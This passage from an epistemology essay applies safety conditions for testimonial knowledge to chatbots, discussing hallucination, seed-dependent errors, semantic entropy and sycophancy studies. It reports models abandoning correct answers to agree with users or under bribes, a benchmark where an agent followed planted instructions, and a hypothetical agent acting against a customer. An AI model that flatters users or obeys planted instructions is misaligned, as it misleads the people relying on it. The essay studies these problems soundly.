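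Horvath's *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* (2008) goes further by removing all of the speaker's evidence. Peter is a perfect informant, who tells people only what is true, whether or not he believes it. A cosmic event that happens once in the history of the universe causes him to announce, in his friend Thomas's living room, that sound waves between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur. Speaking produces such waves, so saying this makes it true. Peter has no source of knowledge on the subject, yet Horvath argues that Thomas's belief passes both the narrow test and the wider one. It passes the wider test only because Horvath stipulates that no similar event could easily have made Peter say something false; otherwise Peter would be no better a source than Mathema's broken calculator.

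### A speaker who would have said it anyway

In Lackey's "almost a liar" case, Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca while out boating. She did see one, she is very reliable about whales, and Phil has good reasons to trust her. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business, and she would have reported an orca even if she hadn't seen one. Lackey concludes that Phil doesn't know there was an orca. Unlike Mrs. Smith and Bertha, Jill believes what she says and knows it to be true, so the fault must lie in what she would have said if she hadn't seen an orca. When there is no orca, her advocacy rate is 100%, and Phil would have believed her every time.

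If orcas are rare on that coast, Jill could easily have seen none, and Phil's belief is unsafe. If orcas swim past every boat, his belief passes the narrow test, as the belief about the ruined roof did, even though Jill's dispositions are the same as when orcas are rare.

A speaker who has no wish to deceive could still easily have misled. In a case from Fred Dretske, George can always recognise a Médoc, which is a wine from Bordeaux. He can also recognise a Chianti, which comes from Tuscany, but he thinks Tuscany is a region of southern Bordeaux. He drinks a Médoc at a dinner party and tells a friend the next day that he had a Bordeaux. George knows this and says it sincerely. But if his host had served Chianti, he would have said the same thing, so his friend can't learn from him whether the wine was a Bordeaux.

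In Stephen Wright's version of Jill's case, the speaker knows that p but says it only because it suits her that the hearer should believe it. Jill, as Graham and Bachman read the case, says that she saw an orca because she saw one, not because she wants to sell tickets. Charlie Pelling defines testimony as safe if the speaker could not easily have given it falsely on the same basis. By that definition Jill's testimony is safe, because she would not easily have reported an orca falsely on the basis of having seen one. If there had been no orca, she would have reported one on a different basis, the wish to sell tickets. The testimony of Wright's speaker is not safe, because she could easily have said something false on the basis that it suited her.

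Phil can't tell which basis Jill is speaking from, and he would have believed her on either, so his belief remains unsafe even if her testimony is safe. In *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, Madison adopts Pelling's definition and adapts Nozick's grandmother case to a father who phones his wife to ask whether their daughter has a cold. She would have said no even if the daughter had one, to spare him worry, and Madison judges his belief unsafe. Yet if she had just looked at the child and was reporting what she saw, her testimony would be safe by Pelling's definition. Whether the hearer's belief is safe depends on the range of situations in which he would have heard and believed the same words, whatever the speaker's basis for saying them.

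Lackey also has a case in which the fault lies with the hearer. Sue, who is reliable about such things, tells Bill that she has seen an orca. Bill trusts her so compulsively that he would have believed her even with overwhelming evidence that she was wrong. Lackey denies that he knows what she tells him. Graham and Bachman doubt that this damages the common-sense view, because its defenders already assume that the hearer is rational. Bill's belief is safe as long as Sue would not easily have said something false, but its safety depends entirely on her, since he would believe her even if she were like Jill.

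### When something else protects the hearer

Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, argues that a hearer's belief can be safe even though the speaker could easily have misled him, if somebody else is listening who would correct the mistake. In his example, Frank pours away any leftover milk every morning, puts the empty carton back in the fridge, and throws it out at noon. Mary and her young son Sonny are staying with him and don't know this. Mary sees the carton and tells Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. Today she is right, because Frank forgot to empty it. Frank is sitting in the kitchen, and if the carton had been empty, he would have corrected her at once.

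Mary could easily have said the same thing falsely, so Goldberg counts her testimony as unsafe. He still counts Sonny's belief as safe, because Frank would have stopped Sonny from believing a falsehood. In the terms used for the pharmacy chatbots, Mary's advocacy rate is 100% when the carton is empty, but Frank reduces the uptake rate to zero.

Lackey replies that the order of events matters. Mary speaks and Sonny believes her before Frank has time to object. Sonny's belief is unsafe at first because it rests on Mary's word alone. Frank's silence makes it safe a few seconds later, but by then it no longer depends on testimony alone. Lackey and Pelling both conclude that Goldberg has not described a safe belief that comes purely from unsafe testimony.

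Madison accepts this dilemma and adds a different criticism. If Frank's presence in the kitchen while Mary speaks makes Sonny's belief safe, it also makes her testimony safe, because she would have withdrawn a false statement as soon as he corrected her. For this to work, Madison has to describe the basis of Mary's testimony broadly enough to include Frank as well as the carton she saw. But Mary is no better at telling full cartons from empty ones when Frank is in the room, so it seems clearer to call her an unsafe source whose mistakes Frank happens to be there to correct.

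*How lucky can you get?* (Goldberg 2007) describes a hearer, Joan, who has learned to believe Ralph, a New York Yankees fan, only when he sounds sure. When the newspaper says that the Yankees have won, Ralph reports the win confidently. When it says that they have lost, he can't accept it and says that they won anyway, but with noticeably less confidence. Pelling and Madison reply that Ralph's actual testimony is safe because it comes from a reliable newspaper. Their reply works only if safety is relative to the basis of his testimony. Joan can tell from Ralph's voice which basis he is speaking from. Phil is in a worse position because he can't tell Jill's basis from her report.

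Hearers can also supply the missing knowledge without noticing. In a case of Graham's, Susan sees a woman knock over a statue in a library and tells Bill who did it. The woman has a twin working nearby. Susan has never heard of the twin and would have mistaken her for the woman. Susan could easily have named the wrong woman, but Bill would not have believed her, because he was looking straight at the twin when he heard the crash.

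Pelling thinks that all such protections spoil the example, because they add something to the speaker's word. He agrees with Goldberg that unsafe testimony can produce a safe belief, but he offers a different case. Farmer Fred constantly worries about a man called Randy trespassing. He hears a rustle in the bushes, assumes Randy made it, and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land". A wild animal could easily have made the noise, but it was Randy. Fred's land stretches much further than his voice carries, so Randy would not have heard the shout if he had been off the land. Fred's testimony is therefore unsafe, but Randy could not easily have formed a false belief from it. Nobody corrects Fred, and Randy has no special knowledge about him.

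Madison objects that Randy's belief is safe only because of where the two men are standing and how loudly Fred shouts. If Fred had shouted from the edge of his property, Randy could have heard him from the public side of the fence. Pelling stipulates that this could not easily have happened. Madison replies that the stipulated facts then help make the belief safe, so they belong to its basis along with Fred's words. He distinguishes them from the laws of logic and the events of ancient history, which also hold in every nearby situation but contribute nothing to the belief's epistemic status.

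Madison concludes that no safe belief can rest solely on unsafe testimony, using a strict definition on which a belief is testimonial only if its epistemic standing depends on nothing but testimony. But he admits that, on this definition, there may be no purely testimonial knowledge at all, even from reliable speakers, because a statement can never guarantee by itself that the hearer could not easily have been wrong. He recommends a more liberal definition, on which he agrees that a hearer can know something on the word of an unsafe source if other facts compensate for the source's unsafety. His disagreement with Goldberg and Pelling is then mostly about terminology. All of them accept that the circumstances surrounding a statement can help determine whether the hearer's belief is safe.

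### The Halloween party

Comesaña (2005), in *Unsafe knowledge*, argues that knowledge doesn't require safety, using a case in which a speaker has a hidden instruction. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell guests to take the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy immediately so that Andy can move the party to Adam's house, down the right road. One guest seriously considers disguising himself as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy correctly tells him that the party is down the left road.

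Comesaña says this guest knows where the party is, and many philosophers find that hard to deny. But the guest could easily have come in disguise, heard the same words from Judy and believed them, and Andy would then have moved the party. So his belief seems unsafe even though Judy never acted on her instruction.

Sosa had already refined his condition in 2002, and the refinement supplies a possible reply. Mark McBride sets it out in a chapter called *Safety*. Let I(p) be an indication that p is true, such as Judy's directions. It indicates the truth outright if

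I(p) □→ p

It indicates the truth only dependently on some condition C if C holds and

(C and I(p)) □→ p, although I(p) □→ p is false.

According to Sosa, someone who relies on an indication that is dependable only under a condition C can have knowledge only if C guides him in accepting it. A driver who trusts her fuel gauge only when the ignition is on meets this requirement. The guest doesn't meet it, because Judy's directions are dependable only if he doesn't look like Michael to her, and he would have believed her whatever he looked like. Sosa's refined condition therefore implies that the guest doesn't know where the party is. Comesaña thinks this is the wrong answer, so he thinks the refinement doesn't help. But a defender of safety can accept that the guest doesn't know. As Zhao (2025) notes in *Safety and Future Dependence*, most objections to safety appeal to intuitions about knowledge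 that its defenders could easily deny.

McBride agrees with Comesaña about the guest but wants to keep safety. He proposes that C need not guide the guest if C could not easily have failed. By the time the guest reaches the crossroads he has made up his mind, so he does not appear as Michael in any close situation, and his belief is safe. If he had settled the matter by tossing a coin, he could easily have worn the disguise. McBride counts the belief in that case as unsafe and is more inclined to deny that it is knowledge, though Comesaña disagrees. *Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) argues instead that the party was never a counterexample to Sosa's refined condition, but that the condition needs an addition because a true belief can satisfy it, or McBride's version of it, without being knowledge.

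Nearness is relative to the time when the belief forms. This favours McBride, since the guest has firmly decided by then. But a near situation may also have a different past, as with the shoes in the showroom, and the guest changed his mind only at the last moment. The second point seems stronger, because Comesaña describes a decision that could easily have gone the other way. If so, the guest's belief is unsafe, and the remaining question is whether it can still be knowledge.

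People are more willing to say that the guest knows than that Phil does, which seems odd because Judy and Jill would both have said the same words even if those words were going to mislead. Graded safety is one possible explanation. If the guest wears the disguise in 1 of 20 nearby situations and Jill sees an orca in 5 of 20 (both figures are invented), the guest's belief has a graded safety of 95% and Phil's only 25%. Judy gives good directions to everyone who doesn't look like Michael, but Phil can learn almost nothing from Jill's report.

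As noted earlier, changing the prompt can't make p false when a chatbot only talks. But Judy, in the party case, can also act: a change in how the guest looked would have led her to phone Andy, and her call would have made her own directions wrong. A software agent that can act as well as answer could also make its own statement false, for instance by confirming a customer's table for eight o'clock and then giving it away because of who he appears to be.

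### Speaker, statement or channel

These cases leave three things that learning from a speaker might depend on: the speaker's knowledge, the reliability of the statement, and the whole channel through which the information reaches the hearer. The cases of Mrs. Smith and Bertha count against requiring the speaker to know, and those of Jill and George show that the speaker's knowledge isn't enough. Lackey favors the reliability of the statement. In *Learning from Words*, she tries to shift attention from the minds of speakers and hearers to their words (Zimmerman 2008).

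One of Lackey's own cases shows why it isn't enough to look only at the statement. Pierre arrives in Chicago for the first time and asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, for directions to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows the way and would not have given these directions unless they were right. But everyone else in that part of the city is a liar or incompetent, and Pierre chose her by luck. Her statement is reliable, yet Lackey denies that Pierre now knows the way, because he could easily have asked somebody else. A customer is in the same position if the pharmacy's website happens to send them to version A.

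Graham adds a case where the hearer learns something the speaker did not assert. Alan lives in Malibu and tells his friend Eddie on the phone that the sky is blue. Alan's colour vision and colour words are both inverted. The sky looks yellow to him, and by "blue" he means yellow, so his assertion is false. Eddie takes the word in its ordinary sense and believes, correctly and safely, that the sky is blue. Graham concludes that hearers rely on the whole information channel, from the facts through the speaker's mind and words to the hearer's understanding of those words.

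| Case | Speaker believes the claim | Speaker could easily have said it falsely | Hearer could easily have been misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha and the deer | No | No | No |
| Jill and the orca | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mary and the milk | Yes | Yes | No, once Frank has had time to object |
| Farmer Fred | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zoe in Chicago | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two columns differ for Mary, Fred and Zoe. Safety is a property of the hearer's belief, so the safety condition should apply to the channel. The advocacy rate still describes the persuader's contribution and is worth reporting separately, because otherwise Mary would get credit for Frank's vigilance.

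A condition on the speaker's knowledge is the hardest one to apply to a persuader that is not a person. In Christopher Green's example, a computer-generated voice phones a cardholder about suspicious activity on her account. If belief requires consciousness, the machine believes nothing and so knows nothing, yet she can surely learn from the call. Some philosophers reply that a machine can't testify, because testifying is an act that requires a conscious speaker. They may be right about the word "testimony", but how easily she could have been misled doesn't depend on whether the call counts as testimony. The machine's honesty wouldn't settle the matter either, because an honest system can also be steered into error.

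A condition on statements suits machines better, since anyone with access to a chatbot can collect and check its answers. But Pelling's definition makes the safety of a statement relative to the speaker's basis for it, and users usually can't tell what an answer is based on. A chatbot might use the same words to recommend a product because it is the best one or because of a sponsor. The test has to cover both possibilities if the user would have believed the answer either way.

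If the unit is the whole channel, it includes whatever decides which system answers, any filter or human reviewer, and the user's habits of checking and misreading. Goldberg makes a similar claim about young children, who can't weigh evidence against what people tell them. He argues that their parents do this for them, so whether a child knows something depends partly on what happens in other people's minds. Treating the whole channel as the unit makes an AI system harder to assess, because the same chatbot can produce safe beliefs in one setting and unsafe ones in another.

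The protectors also have to be dependable. If Frank could easily have gone out for a walk that morning, Sonny could easily have believed that an empty carton was full. Lackey's point about timing implies that they have to act quickly enough, too. A pharmacist who reviews a chatbot's answers every evening may correct a false belief by the next day, but that is too late for a customer who took both drugs at lunchtime.

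## A chatbot that is usually right: varying the random seed

Unlike Jill, a chatbot can answer the same question a hundred times. Its answers will often differ, even though the facts, the question and the model stay the same. Rerunning the question is a way to test Pritchard's argument, published in August 2026, that a chatbot can be right nearly all the time and still go wrong too easily for anyone to gain knowledge just by trusting it.

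### Why being usually right may not be enough

Trusting something involves relying on it, and Pritchard argues that relying on an outcome is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur. Knowledge also requires safety. Generative AI usually gives accurate answers but could easily give false ones, so someone who believes a claim only because a chatbot made it doesn't know that the claim is true, even if it is.

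The argument depends on safety being different from a high success rate. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord. It is statistically reliable, yet he thinks nobody should trust it. Similarly, he thinks skydivers carry a reserve parachute because with two chutes they could not easily end up with none that opens, not because the main chute has a low success rate.

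Pritchard also discusses someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost. She is almost certainly right, but he says she doesn't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. He adds that anyone would be appalled if a friend tore up their ticket because of the odds alone.

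Pritchard's evidence that chatbots easily go wrong is that they hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact and sometimes cite sources that don't exist. He thinks a hallucinating chatbot is neither like a mistaken expert, who is at least trying to be accurate, nor like a liar, who says what she believes to be false. He describes it with Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference". In his view, the chatbot defaults to true answers because it was trained to imitate experts, but it has no concern for truth that would stop it from giving a false one.

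Pritchard accepts that people can learn from chatbots. A user who watches for hallucinations and checks the answers has independent support for her belief, which can make it safe. He also allows that developers might one day build systems safe enough to trust.

### How the seed changes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compares this to a lottery. The software adds the chosen token to the text, where it influences every later draw. The random seed determines how the draws turn out.

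*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which isn't. The paper calls errors like this confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, because they depend on irrelevant details such as the seed.

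Changing the seed is about the smallest change that can alter what a chatbot tells someone, so it defines the narrowest neighbourhood worth testing. Its effect on average accuracy tends to be small. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports that accuracy varied much less across three runs of the same test, with only the randomness changed, than it did when people reworded the questions. But averages can hide larger swings. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for their users, one small model followed planted instructions 57% of the time on one seed and 46% and 47% on two others. Even fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because popular software for running models handles requests in batches, which can slightly change the results.

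A patient who hears the right answer about sotorasib passes the narrow test, because a new seed can't make a true claim false. She fails the wider test, because with another seed she would have wrongly believed that the drug targets KRAS G12D.

### A hundred runs

Suppose a chatbot gets a certain question wrong in 1% of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one wrong answer in n runs is

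1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which for 100 runs is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. If those 100 runs make up the neighbourhood, the hearer's belief will more often than not fail the strict condition. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% brings the figure down to about 10%, but with 1,000 runs it is 63% again. The number of possible runs has no natural limit, so the strict condition fails for any system with any chance of error. Graded safety gives a more useful result: if the hearer believes every answer, it is 99% for the first chatbot and 99.9% for the second.

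Graded safety can give closer situations more weight, but seeds have no meaningful order of closeness. Seed 41 is no more like seed 42 than it is like seed 7,000. Measuring how near the draw came to an error doesn't seem to help either. Suppose the software picks a number between 0 and 1 and writes the correct token if the number is below 0.99. A draw of 0.989 is close to an error only because of the order in which the software lined up the tokens, and it could have used any order. A hearer whose answer came from a draw of 0.989 seems no worse off than one whose answer came from 0.2.

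If only the seed varies, graded safety is the same as the chatbot's success rate on that question, and Pritchard's distinction between safety and statistical reliability disappears. To keep the distinction, he would have to use the strict condition, which no chatbot with any chance of error can meet, or consider changes other than the seed. He doesn't discuss sampling, so it isn't clear which he would choose.

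### One hard case among thirty

A chatbot with an average error rate of 1% could get every question wrong once in 100 runs, or it could get one question in 100 wrong every time. These are very different risks for the person asking, and we can only distinguish them by running each question repeatedly.

Llorente de Pedro, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, put 30 dental cases to ChatGPT-5, entering each one 30 times, each time in a new chat. Each entry included an X-ray and the results of a clinical examination. ChatGPT identified the diseased tooth correctly in 97.1% of the 900 runs. In 26 cases it was right every time, and in three it was wrong once. The other 23 mistakes came from a single case, which it got right in only seven of 30 runs.

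Hardly any of the cases therefore had an error rate close to the 2.9% average. In most, the seed made little or no difference to whether a dentist would have received the right answer, but in the difficult one the dentist would probably have received the wrong answer. This is the generality problem again, since "asking ChatGPT about a tooth" and "asking ChatGPT about this tooth" have different error rates.

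Thirty correct runs also don't show that an error is impossible. A chatbot that answers a question wrongly 9.5% of the time would still get it right 30 times in a row about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, a tester would need 299 runs without a mistake.

In the difficult case, ChatGPT reported using the X-ray in only seven of the 30 runs, the same number in which it found the right tooth. The published counts don't show whether these were the same seven runs, but they suggest that the draw may have decided whether ChatGPT used the image. If so, the dentist was getting answers from two different methods. She might have been able to tell which method produced an answer by asking ChatGPT whether it had used the X-ray, much as Joan could tell from Ralph's voice whether to believe him about the Yankees.

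Errors also tend to recur. *Accuracy and reliability of Manus, ChatGPT, and Claude in case-based dental diagnosis* reports a test in which three AI systems answered the same 117 questions twice. ChatGPT got 30 wrong the first time and 19 of those wrong again, while Claude repeated seven of its 10 errors. If the errors had fallen on questions at random, about seven of ChatGPT's and fewer than one of Claude's would have recurred.

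### Using reruns to find errors

If wrong answers vary with the seed more than right ones do, disagreement between runs is a warning sign. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question and sorted them into groups with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. They then calculated

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

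where sᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If seven answers say KRAS G12C and three say KRAS G12D, H is 0.61. If all ten agree, H is zero. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words.

Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task at separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69. *BEACON* (2026) gives semantic entropy a score of only 0.60 on a newer benchmark, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 0.82.

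Long answers create a further difficulty, because a false statement early in a response makes later ones more likely. In tests of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, Chakrabarti found that a claim was more likely to be false if the one before it was false, by 8% in the smallest model and 71% in the largest. False claims that followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as those that came first in a series, but their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. After the first wrong draw, the model continues consistently from the mistake, so semantic entropy is less likely to flag the false claims that follow.

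### Wrong on every seed

If all ten answers are KRAS G12D, semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training.

Errors that repeat in every run are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model answered each question ten times, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in every run. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers per question from models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between runs, but as many or slightly more of the errors that repeated. On science questions answered by one Llama model, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting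 errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, at detecting errors that repeated. If this pattern holds for today's leading models, rerunning a question will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

In the dental study, for example, Llorente de Pedro and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to list the X-ray findings that supported its diagnosis. In 18 of the 30 cases, the experts marked its list wrong on all 30 runs, mostly because of what it said about the crown of the tooth. The grades were so uniform that their repeatability counted as "almost perfect" on the statistical scale. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports a similar exercise and notes that low variability "should not be confused with correctness".

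A majority vote over several runs can make errors more likely. If a chatbot is wrong in 10% of independent runs, a vote over five runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. But in the dental case, ChatGPT was wrong in 77% of runs. If the wrong runs all named the same tooth, a vote over five would be wrong 91% of the time. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) therefore proposes pooling answers from several different models. Tan and colleagues' results support the idea. On some questions, one Qwen model repeated the same error every time, and a larger Llama model did the same on only 9.6% of them.

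This helps clarify what should count as checking, which Pritchard leaves open. Asking the same chatbot again gives little independent support if its errors recur. Asking a different model gives more, though models trained on similar texts may share some mistakes. Looking up the answer in a drug database or showing the X-ray to another dentist doesn't depend on a language model.

Reruns have a more basic limitation as a test of safety. They vary the random seed but not the facts, so they can't show what a chatbot would say if the facts were different. The pharmacy's version B would call the two drugs safe on every seed, and that consistency would look like a strength. All 30 patients in the dental study had reversible pulpitis, an inflammation from which the inside of the tooth can recover, so the study can't show what ChatGPT would have said about a tooth that couldn't recover. ChatGPT diagnosed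 reversible pulpitis in 96.6% of runs, but a system that gave every patient that diagnosis would have scored 100%.

### Is one failure in a hundred an easy one?

Pritchard's two examples suggest different answers. The flawed parachute is untrustworthy because it comes close to failing each time and because a failure would be fatal. But a critic could say that a 1% chance of death is too high. If the two chutes fail independently, adding a reserve cuts the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so even a skydiver who cared only about success rates would carry one. On this reading, whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the stakes. It is far too high for a question about mixing drugs, but tolerable for one about when a shop closes.

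The lottery case implies a much stricter standard. The chance of winning may be one in many millions, yet Pritchard says the ticket could easily have won. A random seed is also drawn by chance, so by the same reasoning, an error that would occur on one seed in a million could easily have happened, and a chatbot would be trustworthy only if it were perfect.

Developers could remove the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. Every run would then give the same answer, apart from small effects such as batching. But the model itself would be unchanged, and if it used to give a wrong answer to a question most of the time, it would now probably give that answer every time. It would be strange if this alone made the chatbot trustworthy, so variation between seeds can't be the only problem with relying on it.

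There may be another explanation of the lottery case. The ticket holder was thinking only about the odds, so she would have believed she had lost even if she had won. The newspaper would have printed different numbers if different balls had fallen. Its report therefore depends on the draw, even though it may be more likely to contain a misprint than her ticket was to win. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time resembles the newspaper if its answers depend on the facts. Otherwise it resembles the ticket holder. Pritchard can't readily accept this explanation, since it relies on something like sensitivity, which he rejected because of Ernie and the rubbish chute. But it accounts for the difference between odds and newspapers without treating every random draw as a near miss.

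### Do current chatbots fit his description?

Pritchard gives no error rates, and some of his evidence is weak. He notes that tiny changes to an image can make AI describe it wrongly, but the work he cites is from 2019, before today's chatbots existed. Chatbots' readiness to withdraw false statements is also ambiguous evidence, since models that back down when challenged may withdraw true statements too.

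Measured error rates vary greatly with the questions, and newer models do better. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the best models got at most 1% of claims wrong on three sets of factual prompts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that on real ChatGPT conversations, the thinking version of GPT-5 got 4.5% of claims wrong and the older GPT-4o got 12.9% wrong. On prompts chosen for their difficulty, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a factual error rate roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a further substantial drop on conversations that users had flagged for errors.

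Chatbots still make many mistakes on harder questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis 2026) tests models on specialised facts in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and gives no full answer to the remaining 9%. Scores have improved greatly since November 2025, when the best models scored barely above zero on an earlier set of questions (Artificial Analysis 2025). But an error that occurs 12% of the time could easily happen, on almost any reading of "easily", so Pritchard's conclusion holds for questions like these. It is much less secure for everyday questions that a chatbot can look up.

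The same benchmark bears on epistemic indifference because it also reports how often a model answers wrongly, instead of declining or answering only in part, on the questions it fails to get right. The published scores imply a rate of roughly 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, while the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon is 4%. A model that nearly always holds back when it would have been wrong doesn't behave as if it were indifferent to whether its answers are true. Holding back doesn't require great knowledge either, since a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 8%.

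Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as a kind of ordinary statistical error. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises, part of their explanation is that tests which mark answers only right or wrong reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well which of their answers are likely to be correct. If this is right, much of what looks like indifference comes from how developers train and score models, which they can change. The review also cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof doesn't make an error likely on any particular question, so it doesn't show that one could easily have occurred.

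### Whether a chatbot has to understand

Pritchard also argues against trusting a chatbot as one would trust a person, because he claims that generative AI doesn't understand the language it produces and so can't believe what it says. Trusting a person is more than relying on them. Someone who doesn't trust a careless tax adviser might still rely on him because his boss audits his work. Pritchard thinks an informant deserves this fuller trust only if they believe what they say. Lackey's creationist teacher doesn't believe what she teaches, so a pupil who found out would feel betrayed, even though Pritchard agrees that her pupils can and should rely on it.

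The argument from safety doesn't depend on whether a chatbot understands language. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which understands nothing, and Jill understood what she was saying about the orca. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether AI understands language, but his main conclusion doesn't depend on who is right. The supposed lack of understanding helps him explain why a chatbot's errors are so unlike an expert's and so hard to anticipate, but the error rates can explain this without it. If a future chatbot understood its own sentences but still picked the wrong tooth in three runs out of every hundred, the argument would apply to it unchanged.

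## A user who pushes back: varying the prompt

Rewording a question tends to change a chatbot's accuracy more than a new random seed does, and one common rewording adds what the user already thinks. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice she must give before moving out, and says she thinks it's one month. The law in her town requires two months, but the chatbot tells her she's right. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answer less accurate. If her neighbour asks the same question but says she thinks it's two months, the chatbot agrees with her too.

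The neighbour's belief is true, and it passes the narrow test if the law could not easily have been different. On the wider test, it is safe only if she could not easily have got a false answer, which depends on her hint. If she had just read the rule in her lease, she could not easily have suggested one month, so her belief is safe, though only thanks to the lease. If she was half remembering what a friend once told her, she could easily have typed "one month", so her belief is true only by luck.

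In either case, a chatbot that always agrees leaves the odds that she is right unchanged, as version B of the pharmacy chatbot does. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) derive a similar result for users who reason by Bayes' rule. Each user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies examples chosen to fit it, which the user mistakes for a fair sample. Averaged over such users, the probability of each hypothesis stays the same, but each user grows more confident in the one she stated.

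They also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. Among people who got further examples from an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random examples. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. The neighbour may likewise leave the conversation more confident in her answer without having learned anything about the law.

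### The truth margin and the shift

Most chatbots correct some wrong hints and accept others. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, explain the difference by splitting each change of answer into two parts. The truth margin is how strongly a model favours the true answer, a, over a particular false one, b, when the prompt is neutral:

S₀ = log P(a) − log P(b)

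Here P is the probability the model assigns to an answer. If pressure towards b changes the margin to S₁, the shift is S₁ − S₀. The model flips when its margin goes from positive to negative, which requires a shift towards b larger than the truth margin.

In an invented example, a model gives "two months", the true answer, a probability of 90% and "one month" 10%. Its truth margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. The tenant's hint lowers the margin by 3, to −0.8, so the model now gives "one month" a probability of 69%. If the model had started at 99% on the true answer, the same hint would have lowered its margin from 4.6 to 1.6, and it would still have favoured "two months".

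A weaker hint can do harm without causing a flip. A shift of −1 would reduce the first margin from 2.2 to 1.2, so the true answer would still be more probable. But a chatbot that samples its words according to their probabilities would give the false answer 23% of the time, up from 10%.

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 openly available models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers, and they kept only questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt. They then applied eight kinds of pressure, each endorsing the false answer, and measured how often the model switched to it. Four were statements of the user's own belief, and these flipped more answers as the user's stated certainty rose: 17% for "very unsure", then 24%, 34%, and 47% for "very sure". An expert's opinion flipped 55% of answers, a random person's testimonial 46%, a bribe 33% and a majority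 opinion 21%. Five control prompts that gave social context, such as that the user was a professor, without endorsing an answer flipped fewer than 1%.

These rates don't match how much evidence each kind of pressure provides. Offering the model a bribe gives it no evidence about which answer is true, yet this flipped more answers than telling it that most people disagreed with it.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, reduced the average flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on matched questions. It did so mainly by increasing the truth margin, by a median of 10.75. Tuned models moved about as much under pressure as raw ones, relative to the spread of their own margins. Tuning made 17 of 23 models more robust under the pressure that affected them most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and some of these became much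 worse. Larger models had bigger margins whether tuned or raw, but larger tuned models moved less, while larger raw models moved slightly more.

If a model accepts only some wrong hints, its agreement gives the neighbour some evidence that her hint is right. Suppose she was equally likely to hint at the right or the wrong answer, and the model confirms every right hint and 34% of wrong ones. Its agreement then raises the odds that her hint is right from even to about 3 to 1 (1 divided by 0.34).

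All of these hints came with the question. Objecting after the model has answered can be far more effective. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found this with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the tuned models switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. A large margin protected the answer well in the first message but, in most of these models, gave little protection in the reply.

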